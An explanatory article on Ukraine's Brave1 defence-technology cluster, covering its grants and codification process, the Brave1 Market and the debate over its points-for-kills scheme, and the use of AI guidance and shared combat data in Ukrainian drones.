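# Brave1: Ukraine's state defence-technology cluster and its AI and drone projects

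## How Brave1 began and what its first grants paid for, 2023 to 2024

Brave1 is a Ukrainian government platform that links weapons developers with the armed forces, ministries and investors. It receives proposals for new military technology, gives grants to some of them, arranges tests and helps makers complete the paperwork required before the state can buy their products. Six state bodies launched it in Kyiv on 26 April 2023, fourteen months after Russia began its full-scale invasion.

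By then cheap drones had changed how both armies fought. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft that its operator steers using video from its onboard camera, often as a single-use guided munition. FPV drones made up for part of Ukraine's shortage of artillery, and state purchases of them rose from 500 in 2022 to about 100,000 in 2023, according to *Overview of Ukraine’s developing mil-tech sector* (Kushnerska, 2024). Nataliia Kushnerska was Brave1's chief operating officer, and most published figures on Brave1 come from her, from ministers or from their press offices.

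An FPV drone usually depends on a radio link to its operator, which a jammer near the target can cut before the drone arrives. This is a form of electronic warfare (EW), which covers jamming or faking an enemy's radio and satellite-navigation signals and protecting one's own. When operators change frequencies, the other side adjusts its jammers to match, so equipment on both sides quickly becomes outdated.

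An army in that position has to buy from many small firms and keep buying new versions. Ukraine's rules made both hard. Deputy digital minister Oleksandr Bornyakov said in The Record's *Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation on building a military tech sector* (October 2023) that the country had almost no private defence sector before February 2022. Firms could not start mass production without insurance, and insurers wanted to see mass production first. Bornyakov also said that the state had capped profit at 1%. In Ukrinform's *Mykhailo Fedorov, Vice PM for Development of Education, Science, and Technology* (2023), his minister, Fedorov, specified that the rules allowed 1% profit on foreign components and 30% on a firm's own goods and services. This left little profit for firms that built drones from imported parts, and Fedorov said it drove manufacturers abroad or led them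 to work around the limit in their paperwork. The government raised the 1% limit to 25%.

This reform came before Brave1, as part of the Army of Drones, a state programme that first bought drones with donations to UNITED24, the government's fundraising platform, and then looked for local producers. By April 2023 the programme had contracted more than 3,800 drone systems for over UAH 4.1 billion. As Kushnerska explained in Ukrinform's *Natalia Kushnerska, CEO at the Brave1 defense tech cluster* (2025), the programme also showed that Ukraine had enough inventions, but most makers could not get them approved and bought. Volunteers were still supplying most of the drones at the front, with money they had raised themselves.

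Brave1's founders were the ministries of Digital Transformation, Defence, Strategic Industries and Economy, the General Staff of the Armed Forces, and the National Security and Defence Council. They signed a memorandum of cooperation at the launch, according to *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (Ministry of Economy of Ukraine, 2023). Fedorov, who was also a deputy prime minister, initiated the project. His ministry began by putting government services online and moved into drones and pilot training only after the invasion, Defense One (2023) reported. He wanted to "turn the government, in fact, into a venture investor". Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, was looking for mature products that the army could use soon, and expected Brave1 to bring rougher ideas up to that level.

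Fedorov gave two figures for Brave1's initial funding, both small for a country at war. At the launch he spoke of more than UAH 100 million (about $2.7 million) for grants, as quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches platform for development of innovations in defense sector*. In the Ukrinform interview, published the next day, he put the initial budget at UAH 50 million. The smaller sum may have been a first instalment.

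### From application to purchase

Suppose a few engineers have built a prototype of an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a robot that carries supplies, wounded soldiers or weapons. They may have met at a hackathon, a short contest in which teams work on a problem together. Fedorov's ministry often ran defence hackathons and valued them as a source of ideas, but they come before the formal process, and a team that leaves one with a good design still has to go through all of that process.

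Companies, students and garage workshops can apply by registering on Brave1's website and describing their product. Brave1 checks the team for ties to Russia, and military experts score the product. More than 500 General Staff specialists took part in these reviews in 2023, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian innovators want to bring life-saving robots to the battlefield*, and products with a medium or high score could receive support. Officials from the founding bodies also comment on the product through the platform, so the team doesn't have to visit each government office.

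Most products that pass the review receive "Brave1 status". In November 2023 Fedorov said that 446 of 820 submissions had passed and 390 had the status, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *BRAVE1 defense cluster registers more than 820 developments in seven months*. A robot with this status can go on a fast track to certification if officials also rate it a top priority.

The team can now apply for a grant. A separate group of experts assesses the application, and Brave1's supervisory board decides. The size of the grant depends on the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a product proven in use. At the launch, Fedorov was considering grants of $5,000, $25,000, $50,000 and $75,000.

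Tests come next, first at a proving ground and then with a combat unit. Ukrinform's *Ukraine conducts large-scale testing of ground robotic platforms* describes a trial in spring 2025 to which fifty teams brought more than 70 ground robots. The Kyiv Independent reported that testers assessed the robots' load capacity, mobility, resistance to jamming and usefulness to troops.

The Defence Ministry then has to codify the robot, which means entering it in the military supply catalogue under NATO rules. The state can buy only codified products, as Odessa Journal's *Four more developments from Brave1 participants will be able to operate* explained. Brave1 helps with templates for the design documents, but the ministry decides whether to codify the product. Until March 2026, the state also had to confirm beforehand that it urgently needed the product, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's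 *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products and accelerates the contracting*.

Nor does codification guarantee an order. The Defence Procurement Agency, part of the Defence Ministry, asks verified suppliers for offers and picks among them, as set out in the US International Trade Administration's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide*. Brave1 passes the ministry its lists of tested and codified products, and the ministry signs the contracts. (From 2025 units could also order through an online marketplace, Brave1 Market.)

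Brave1 runs the intake, the grants and much of the testing, but others control the two steps that bring a small firm steady income. Brave1 can try to influence those steps from outside. Its operations director, Iryna Zabolotna, said in August 2026 that her team drafts regulations with the ministries (24 Канал, *Ми вже думаємо про наше майбутнє і про закінчення війни*).

In September 2023, inventors still called the bureaucracy "very long and expensive", according to Olena Babykina, who ran a private support platform called Brave Inventors. Many of them gave a prototype to a unit they knew and improved it from the soldiers' comments. Bornyakov knew of firms that made perhaps 50 drones a month for one battalion and did not want to work with the state. He was content to leave them alone as long as they kept people alive, but he objected that nobody else learned from such arrangements, since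 the General Staff might never hear of a drone that worked. As late as April 2025, Kushnerska herself complained that a product often needed an update before it had got through codification and reached its users.

### What the grants came to

Brave1 opened its grant programme in July 2023. The first recipients included makers of jam-protected drones, remotely operated robots, mine-detection systems and AI software for analysis, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defence Tech cluster invests $225,000 in 15 projects for Ukraine’s army*. UNN's *The Brave1 defense cluster has already provided 186 grants worth $3.2 million* (2024) and Ukraine Business News' running digest *Brave1* gave totals for the following months, all of which came from Brave1 or Fedorov.

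| Date | Products registered | Passed military review | Funded | Grants in total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 412 | 200 | 15 | $225,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| November 2023 | 820 | 446 | more than 80 | $1.5 million | Interfax-Ukraine |
| Spring 2024 | 1,600 | not given | 186 | $3.2 million | UNN |
| October 2024 | not given | not given | not given | $8 million | Ukraine Business News |

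In its first year Brave1 awarded 186 grants totalling $3.2 million, an average of about $17,000. That was about the price of two Sirko-S1 cargo robots, which the Ukrainian firm SkyLab priced at $8,000 to $10,000 each in 2023. A grant of that size pays for a prototype and some testing, but not a production line. One start-up, Rcam, received $25,000 in 2024 to finish the research phase of a battlefield surveillance camera. Kushnerska has argued that even the $5,000 grants mattered, because teams took them as a sign that the state needed them. That is plausible, though she was not a neutral source.

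In spring 2024 Brave1 had 1,600 products on its register. Of these, 186 (about one in nine) had received grants and 60 (about one in 27) had been codified, which meant the state could buy them. The 60 are not a subset of the 186, since a maker can codify a product without taking a grant. Reports tend to confuse these figures. UNN gave them correctly, but a few lines later said the cluster's members had "developed 1,600 projects", although a team can register a product with little more than a form and a description.

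The budget raises a different question. The state set aside UAH 1.5 billion for Brave1 in 2024, roughly $39 million, and from May that year the programme offered larger grants of UAH 500,000 to 2 million. Yet in mid-October Fedorov put the total that companies had received since the start at $8 million. Six months later Kushnerska counted more than 500 grants worth over UAH 2.2 billion, above $50 million. Either most of that money went out in a rush around the turn of the year, or Fedorov was counting payments and Kushnerska awards. (By 2026 the Defence Ministry was reporting nearly 1,000 grants and more than UAH 5.8 billion, in *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*.)

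Estimates of private investment vary even more. Kushnerska put the sums raised through Brave1 at $8 million in 2023 and $40 million in 2024. A study by Brave1 and the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that investment in Ukrainian defence start-ups in 2023 was no more than $5 million. In autumn 2024, Bornyakov guessed that the overall figure was half a billion dollars but said there was much he did not know, according to Ukrinform's *Government to determine priority areas for grants as part of Brave1 cluster*. He also said that drones no longer needed state grants because the industry was growing by itself, and that the money should go to areas such as electronic warfare and AI.

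### Himera and Liut

Himera makes tactical radios that keep working under jamming, along with repeaters and network-management software. It often appears in lists of Brave1's successes, but it dates from 2022, before Brave1 existed, and its investments on record came from other sources. A fund called Nezlamni invested an undisclosed sum in autumn 2024. Himera then raised more than $2.5 million in December 2025 and $5 million in November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *HIMERA Raises $5 Million in Foreign Investment to Develop Secure Communications* (2026). The Norwegian fund Gardar led the $5 million round, and Brave1 was not among the six investors Militarnyi named. The $5 million is evidence that investors like Himera's radios, but it is only weak evidence about Brave1, which may well have helped with introductions or tests that left little public trace.

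Liut ("Fury") is a wheeled robot with a machine gun, small enough to fit in the back of a pickup truck, which a soldier steers from cover up to two kilometres away. In an October 2023 interview, Bornyakov said that a robotic machine gun had passed certification in about two months, instead of the usual three to five years, and that the first dozens were already at the front. He did not name the robot, but his interview is the source of the common account that Brave1 gave Liut priority status and had it at the front within two months.

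The dates do not fit Liut. Ukrinform's *Digital transformation minister shows Ukrainian combat robot 'Liut'* reports that Fedorov presented a finished experimental sample as a Brave1 technology on 30 September 2023, and said that it had passed field tests and that the team was preparing to expand production. Some months later, according to Defence ReDefined, the makers were still fixing minor defects and drafting their codification papers. Militarnyi's *Liut ground drone has been codified for the Armed Forces of Ukraine* describes a September 2024 attack near Volfyno, in Russia's Kursk region, in which a special operations unit used Liut with FPV drones and a mortar. The robot took several hits from grenade launchers and drove back. The Defence Ministry announced Liut's approval only on 18 March 2025, almost eighteen months after Fedorov's presentation (Haftko, 2025, *Liut robotic system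 armed with machine gun approved for use*). Bornyakov either meant another machine or described as finished something that had barely begun.

Brave1's role in Liut is clearer than its role in Himera, but still modest. In his announcement, Fedorov mentioned tests and publicity but no grant for the robot. Donors helped pay for units. UNITED24's *NAFO Drone Part IV* appeal sought $160,000 to buy ten at $16,000 each, a unit price close to the average first-year grant. InVenture now lists a successor, Liut 2, among the products of UFORCE and its partners. UFORCE unites nine Ukrainian companies and raised $50 million in March 2026 at a valuation above $1 billion, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Its best-known product is the Magura naval drone, so the valuation is not a measure of Liut's worth.

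Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings* recounts how a Liut robot pinned down a Russian infantry assault on a foggy day on the Novopavlivka front until artillery and FPV drones finished it off. That unit's robots mostly carry supplies, though.

### Did Brave1 create the markets?

On Brave1's first anniversary, Kushnerska said in Ukrinform's *More than 1,600 developments registered on Brave1 platform* that markets for electronic warfare (EW) and ground robots had formed alongside the existing drone market. The EW market had more than 50 companies, and the ground robot market had more than 60. The number of EW products on the platform had grown from about 10 to over 100 in less than a year. By July 2024, she counted about 80 EW companies, up from fewer than 10 a year earlier, and more than 200 registered ground robots, of which over 50 had been tested and 21 certified.

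Some of this growth comes from how firms were counted. The register opened in April 2023, so it would have been nearly empty that summer however many firms existed, and would have filled up as they heard of it. Ground robots were in development before then. State and private makers showed new ones at a Kyiv arms fair in 2021, and university engineers in Lviv had worked on them since 2014, according to Lviv Polytechnic (2021). Oleksandr Navarenko, a 59-year-old combat engineer, began building his own after his unit came under tank fire in the summer of 2022. SkyLab's lead engineer had the idea for his robot in March 2023, a month before Brave1 launched.

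The war created demand for jammers and ground robots, because Russian drones threatened every trench and vehicle, and an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy had good reason to send machines forward instead. The change in the profit rules and bulk orders also helped. Janes reported that UNITED24 was buying hundreds of ground robots for the army. I would be surprised if small grants had mattered more than these factors combined.

 

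Brave1 has a better claim to credit for the narrower job of helping makers turn soldiers' workshop projects into products the Defence Ministry can order, which was the platform's purpose. No ground robot had codification before Brave1 started, and by April 2025 dozens did. The Army of Drones had set an example here too. Approved drone models rose from seven in February 2023 to 62 that September, an increase Fedorov credited to a fast track for approvals.

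In the April 2025 interview, Ukrinform asked Kushnerska what share of the products on the battlefield came from Brave1 companies. She replied that a general estimate was difficult, but that about 90% of drone and ground-robot makers were members and "perhaps at least 80 percent" of Ukraine's defence-technology companies were registered on the platform. Her answer is the source of the best-known figure for Brave1's reach, that 80% of the technology at the front comes from its members. Ukrinform's introduction to the interview gave the figure as 80% of the high-tech weapons in use, with "roots in Brave1", and its news summary, *ShaBlia turrets, Rys platforms, Liut combat robot*, gave it as about 80% of the solutions at the front. Kushnerska's answer supports neither version, because she was guessing at a share of companies. A company that registered in 2024 with a drone it had been selling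 since 2022 would count towards her 80%, even if Brave1 had never funded it.

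## A marketplace where units pay with combat points, 2025 to 2026

Units could learn about promising drones from Brave1's tests, but they had no quick way to get them from the state. Brave1 Market, a state website for comparing and ordering military equipment, opened in April 2025 to provide one. Anyone could browse an open catalogue, and soldiers could also enter a closed one through DELTA, the military's system for sharing battlefield information. They could contact makers directly and buy with their unit's own funds, whether or not the Defence Ministry had codified the product. A unit could therefore try a new version while its maker was still completing the paperwork for central purchase.

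In its first days the site listed over a thousand items, from drones and jammers to loose components, and buyers could leave reviews, as Khomenko reported in *Ukraine Launches Point-Based Rewards for Drone Operators*. Units had to find the money for their purchases, and some of it came from the Army of Drones Bonus programme, a contest that the government started as a trial in August 2024. Units in the contest earn ePoints (in Ukrainian, yeBaly) for combat results that they can prove on video. At first they exchanged the points for cash, which many used alongside donations to buy equipment, according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Since 1 August 2025 they have been able to spend the points directly on Brave1 Market.

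### From a strike to a delivery

Suppose a drone crew destroys a Russian tank and kills an infantryman in autumn 2025. The crew uploads footage of both strikes to DELTA. Analysts at an undisclosed office in Kyiv check the time stamps, decide whether each strike damaged or destroyed its target, and credit the points to the unit rather than the pilot. By 2026, each claim needed at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

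The tank earns the unit 40 points and the soldier 12, according to the values Barker (2025) reported for The New York Times that October in *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, had listed some prices in a video in June. A basic single-use attack drone cost 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera 4.5, and a Vampire, a heavy bomber drone that carries up to 15 kilograms, 43. At those prices, the unit can spend all 52 points on one Vampire and two thermal-camera drones.

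Units pay no money for the drones. The Defence Procurement Agency contracts with the makers and pays them through its ordering system, DOT-Chain Defence, and the makers send the drones straight to the units, as Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation explained in *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025).

The best units trade on a much larger scale. Brovdi said that his former brigade, known as Magyar's Birds, hit about 6,500 targets in May 2025, earned more than 25,000 points and exchanged them for 600 Vampires. At his listed price of 43 points each, 600 Vampires come to 25,800 points, which is consistent with his account.

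The state changes the point values as the fighting changes. Units at first earned two points for killing a soldier, and six from October 2024. Barker dates the next increase, to 12, to May 2025, but Brave1 told the BBC that July that the value was still six. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, on a government website, dates the increase to September, which fits the July figure better. By October, killing a Russian drone pilot earned 25 points, and a multiple rocket launcher was worth up to 70, compared with 50 in the spring. Capturing a soldier with a drone's help earned 120, ten times as much as killing one.

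The Washington Post reported in May 2026 that the values are now classified, so outsiders can no longer work through a current purchase in this way. In November 2026 National Guard units had accumulated 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That comes to roughly $115 a point.

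### Orders and deliveries

All the totals come from ministers and their press offices, whose announcements sometimes count orders and sometimes deliveries. The January 2026 figures below are from ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* (2026), and the later ones are from two Defence Ministry statements, *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* and *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders*.

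| Date | Ordered with ePoints | Delivered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 22,000 items worth over UAH 1 billion | equipment worth over UAH 266 million | Ministry of Digital Transformation |
| 29 January 2026 | 240,000 drones | over 160,000 drones | ArmyInform |
| June 2026 | over 500,000 drones, within UAH 33 billion of equipment | not given | Ministry of Defence |
| First year, to summer 2026 | equipment worth $1 billion | about 500,000 items, to more than 400 units | Ministry of Defence |

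In June the ministry said units had ordered more than 500,000 drones, and some weeks later it said they had received about 500,000 items. Deliveries may have caught up by then, or someone may have relabelled the earlier total. Orders kept growing, and by late September units had ordered over 590,000 drones in 2026 alone, according to Ukrinform's *Військові цьогоріч замовили понад 590 тисяч дронів на Brave1 Market* (2026).

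Some 2026 reports give a much lower total. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and NATO are funding joint teams* (2026) puts Brave1's procurement orders at over $235 million "as of June 2026", without citing a source. The figure is probably out of date, since orders stood at UAH 8.5 billion, or about $200 million, on 5 December 2025, according to UNN, and would have passed $235 million within weeks. The same article puts Brave1's grants at $50 million, a level they had reached by April 2025.

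Both ministries' announcements, in August 2025 and January 2026, gave an average delivery time of ten days, which probably covered only goods that makers already had in stock. In January, up to 80,000 of the 240,000 drones had not arrived. Units had ordered roughly 160,000 since the end of October, or about 1,800 a day, so a ten-day wait for all goods would have left only some 18,000 outstanding, unless orders surged in January. The later figures explicitly cover stocked items. The Defence Ministry's *Troops order the largest volume of UAVs, UGVs and EW systems* gives an average of eight days for these in July 2026, down from 10–14, and the ministry's first-year statement gives seven.

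### How much of the army's supply this is

DOT-Chain Defence processes ePoints orders, and units can also use it to spend budget money, choosing from their own catalogue. The Defence Procurement Agency launched it in July 2025 with twelve brigades and UAH 600 million, or UAH 50 million each. The agency (2025) said the brigades placed 43 orders for nearly 7,000 drones in the first two weeks, and that the drones arrived more than four times faster than under the standard procedure.

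Soldiers and makers had reason to welcome that. The drone maker Deviro recalled waits of seven to ten months, in Censor.NET's *How DOT-Chain Defence is changing rules of game for Ukraine's drone industry*. Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone battalion, complained there that equipment used to be outdated by the time it arrived. Denys Poliachenko, an officer of the 25th Brigade, got his first 100 fibre-optic drones in ten days. (These trail a thin cable that carries the control signal, so jammers can't cut the link.)

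By August 2026, 486 units were using DOT-Chain Defence and had received more than 1.2 million drones and other items, according to InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026). By November the total was over 1.5 million items worth more than UAH 100 billion. Stocked goods took eight days on average to arrive and pre-orders took six weeks, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). January's backlog on Brave1 Market would also have taken about six weeks to build up.

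Most drones still come through central supply. The General Staff lists the technical specifications it needs, without brand names, and a rating based on combat data determines which products the state buys, according to the ministry's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026). Mukhina (2026) reports in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* that one in five drones the Defence Procurement Agency buys reaches the troops through DOT-Chain Defence. That is a large share for a system barely a year old, but in autumn 2025 the ministry had planned to reach 70% within a year.

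The share that units buy with points is even smaller. DOT-Chain's delivery totals include ePoints orders, so adding Brave1 Market's figures to them would count the same drones twice. If about 500,000 of the 1.2 million items in the first year came from ePoints, ePoints accounted for roughly 8% of the agency's drone purchases. The estimate is rough because both totals include some other equipment, and it leaves out drones that units buy with donations.

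Units may soon have less say over purchases. LB.ua reported in October 2026 that the ministry was moving purchases to tenders decided mainly on lowest price, and it was unclear how this would affect orders that units place themselves.

### The dispute over rewarding kills

The practical argument for the marketplace is that commanders know what works on their stretch of the front. Taras Chmut, a member of the agency's supervisory board, argued in a statement from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence that an army buying for stock ends up with "some drone" instead of the one it needs. Manufacturers can see how their product ranks, how many missions it has carried out and which units use it most. The state gets a record of the targets drones hit, which numbered nearly 820,000 in 2025 according to the President of Ukraine's *Today, More Than 80% of Enemy Targets Are Destroyed by Drones* (2026). Firms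 can also train AI on the footage.

None of this requires awarding points for kills, but the argument for doing so is that points motivate tired crews and let the government steer them. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," Fedorov told the BBC. The BBC contacted more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. Jack, a soldier in the 22nd Mechanised Brigade, called the scheme "a decent motivation" for worn-out men. Another soldier, Snake, said points would not stop people fleeing from the military.

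Units reported killing over 18,000 Russian soldiers with drones in September 2025, when the state doubled the reward, and "neutralising" 35,000 in December. The rise seems to support Fedorov, and the points may well have shifted crews towards infantry, but these totals can't show by how much. The December count may include the seriously wounded, as later monthly totals do. The number of drone units in the contest had also risen from 95 in August to 400 by early November (DroneXL, 2025), and Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less cover. A unit that earns more for a kill also has more reason to film it and send in the video.

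Some soldiers object to the scheme in principle. Dymytro told the BBC that it came from a "twisted mental habit of turning everything into profit", even death. When Barker asked Fedorov whether it was dehumanising, he replied that the inhumane thing was to start a full-scale war in the 21st century. Fedorov was right about who is to blame for the war, but he didn't address Dymytro's objection.

The scheme also raises a legal question, because Britain's manual on the law of armed conflict prohibits rewards for killing or wounding all enemies or a class of them, such as officers, but allows rewards for capturing them unharmed. Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, quoted this rule in the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) but concluded that Ukraine's scheme does not appear to break the law. He argued that bounties are unlawful because they invite soldiers to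 kill people who have surrendered or can no longer fight, whereas Ukraine rewards attacks that the law already permits. He did not explain how the scheme would satisfy the broader British wording.

The high reward for prisoners should encourage crews to accept surrenders, since they gain far more that way than by killing. Two US military lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that compulsory video also discourages unlawful strikes by leaving evidence. They conceded that a unit might withhold doubtful footage, and that chasing points could lead to reckless attacks.

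Another complaint is that strong units pull further ahead. Fedorov called the scheme a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which units earn drones through kills and use them to kill more. He intends this, because it sends scarce drones to crews who use them well. According to the Defence Ministry's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026), points buy equipment on top of central supply, so a unit with few points still gets its regular deliveries. Some infantry units have set up drone teams to compete. But a brigade that starts with poor drones will take longer to earn better ones.

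Vitaliy Deynega, founder of the military charity Come Back Alive, doubted that the state could honour all the points it gave out. He called the scheme a kind of "financial pyramid" in a column quoted in dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*. So far the state has kept paying, with orders of more than UAH 5 billion in June 2026, though the January backlog suggests supply did not always keep up.

Points also give units a reason to exaggerate. In December 2024 one brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's best-known drone units, and its neighbours objected. The journalist Yurii Butusov investigated and described the case in *Destruction rating*. He found that the brigade had fought well, but that its entries counted some dead soldiers several times, included two assault groups it had not killed, and listed an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed. Officials deducted 300 points,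 enough for about seven Vampires at the prices Brovdi later gave, and let neighbouring units check reports. Butusov took the quick correction as a sign that verification worked. He also warned that units would compete for targets if they could see each other's results. Soldiers later said that crews did argue over who had hit a vehicle first, and Dymytro said that some crews attacked vehicles already out of action to earn points.

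The most serious objection concerns work that earns few or no points. Al-Majdalani (2026) applies Goodhart's law in *Gamified War in Ukraine*. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Deynega gave the example of Pokrovsk, a city that Russian forces were trying to outflank. He wrote that no unit earned points for preventing this, and that the table of point values, rather than the commander, was setting priorities.

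Ryan O'Leary, an American who had led a company in Ukraine's 59th Brigade, made a similar charge in early 2026, arguing that ePoints had drawn drone crews to infantry at the front line while Russian supply vehicles and drone teams 10 to 40 kilometres back went largely untouched. Gusiev's *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* reports two replies. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a reconnaissance officer in the same brigade, agreed about the problem but said that Russian jamming now stopped most FPV drones from reaching that far. Brovdi said that his units struck at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres because the corps commanders they supported all asked for attacks on infantry. Infantry made up 39% of their targets, against a planned 30%. If he is right, changing the points alone would not have sent the drones deeper.

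The government has responded mainly by adding tasks that earn points. Units can now earn them for reconnaissance, for ground-robot missions that bring supplies or evacuate the wounded, and for the work of snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down Shahed attack drones. Units also get a points multiplier for new uses of unmanned systems, according to the ministry's *Updated e-Points system*. Al-Majdalani notes that evacuating a wounded comrade by robot earns more points than hitting an infantry position.

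This helps more with tasks that a crew can film and an analyst can count than with holding a city, where success may mean that nothing happens. The incentives for striking far behind the front, at least, seem to have improved. By June 2026 the analyst Kateryna Stepanenko saw units targeting barracks, infrastructure and trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front, according to *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026). She considered the points one of several reasons for Ukraine's recent momentum.

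## AI guidance and shared combat data, 2023 to 2026

Points do not help a crew whose drone loses its signal just before it hits. Russian units place portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres beside valuable vehicles and guns, and hills and buildings can also cut the signal. Operators interviewed for Kateryna Bondar's study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeeded only 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots typically managed 30 to 50%. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published the study in March 2025.

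With terminal guidance, software steers the drone for the last stretch of its flight. The pilot flies by hand until the target appears on camera, then marks it while the link still works. The software tracks the marked target and steers towards it, even after jamming cuts the link. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards a weak spot for as long as the link holds. Without that adjustment, the drone will probably hit some part of a tank but may only disable it. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law makes a guidance module that costs around $50 to $100, and the pilot hands over control to it by flipping one switch.

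Ukrainian sources often call any drone with such software "autonomous", though it may have little beyond terminal guidance. Target recognition is a separate ability, in which software identifies objects such as tanks or trucks before a person has marked anything. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that the Defence Ministry approved in September 2023, was an early example. Navigation without satellites gets a drone to the right area when jammers block GPS, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored images. The US Defense Department defines a fully autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

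### Two reports from 2025

Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She reported that software guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The reported drop from eight or nine drones per target to one or two roughly follows from those hit rates, so it isn't separate evidence. The figures are estimates from people who use or sell the systems, not results from a controlled trial. A skilled pilot who already hits 30 to 50% of the time would gain much less than a novice. But the gains for novices may matter more to an army short of trained people, since novices could learn to use the software in a day or less.

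Very few Ukrainian drones had AI guidance. In 2024, when the country was making nearly 2 million drones a year, its forces began buying 10,000 with AI functions, or about one in 200. Bondar also found no system at the front that could locate, select and attack targets entirely by itself.

Three months later, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War in Washington was more sceptical. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), she wrote that neither army was using AI drones at scale. She cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". It worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but crews struggled to bring small quadcopters close enough to a target to use it, and the drones had trouble following moving targets. The manufacturer also said that FPV cameras could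 not recognise a target from 500 metres, whereas Bondar had put the average recognition range in combat at one kilometre. Camera quality may explain the difference, since many cheap drones carry analogue cameras with a poor picture.

Another drone company's chief executive pointed to the position of Russia's jammers. Russia had placed many along the front line rather than beside the target, so crews had trouble keeping contact with their drones from the moment of launch. Terminal guidance doesn't help if the pilot loses contact before anyone has seen a target. Both armies turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which needed no new software.

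The two reports conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Bondar's hit rates seem to describe drones that got within sight of a target, while Stepanenko explained why many drones never got that close.

On 29 May 2025 Fedorov announced that Brave1 had created and battle-tested a "mothership", a large drone that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets such as parked aircraft by itself. Stepanenko thought it was unclear how effective and autonomous the drone really was, because tests were still under way.

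By June 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine had reported, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, that dozens of systems with AI or computer vision were working at the front. It wanted to equip every frontline drone with them as quickly as possible. The ministry counted types of system, not drones, so its statement does not show how far Ukraine had moved from Bondar's figure of one in 200. The clearer changes in 2026 were that firms gained access to the army's combat footage and that an interceptor drone flew itself from launch to impact in combat.

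### The Dataroom and Avengers Labs

People train recognition software by marking the tanks or drones in a large number of images, and the software learns to find similar objects in new ones. It needs fresh images whenever the enemy changes its camouflage or decoys. Each Ukrainian firm had gathered its own small collection from social media or its work with combat units, which was enough for simple products.

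Brave1 Dataroom, launched in January 2026, is a secure online workspace where Ukrainian firms that pass a security check can train AI models on shared combat data. They can then test whether a model recognises a Shahed drone at night or in bad weather. Soldiers collected the data, which at first consisted of ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds. The Defence Ministry set up the Dataroom with the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the American company Palantir, which supplied the software, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*.

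More than 100 firms had access by June 2026. The ministry said that real combat data significantly improved the accuracy of their software, but it published no measurements. Some of these firms may not have produced anything that works.

Avengers Labs covers a wider range of targets and belongs more directly to the military. The Defence Ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, which also created DELTA, developed it. Its 5 million annotated frames show tanks, artillery, air defences and infantry as well as drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most of the frames come from DELTA, where units also upload the videos that earn them ePoints. The ministry opened the platform to Ukrainian firms in August 2026, and by late September more than 30 were using it. Three products tested there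 had reached the battlefield, RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* reported.

The ministry had already used the same images to train its own detection system, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's account, detects 70% of all enemy targets. That figure is the share of targets the software detects in video, whereas Bondar's 70–80% refers to hits. The ministry didn't say how often the software reports a target that isn't there. A drone acting without a pilot might attack a false target that an analyst at a screen could dismiss in seconds.

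### What Britain gets

In March 2026, Ukraine's government passed a resolution that lets foreign partners train AI models on battlefield data without direct access to sensitive databases. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that allies and foreign companies had been asking for the data. Britain became the first such partner when President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed a declaration on AI cooperation in Kyiv on 24 August. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* commits both sides to respect each other's control of their data, but it is not legally binding.

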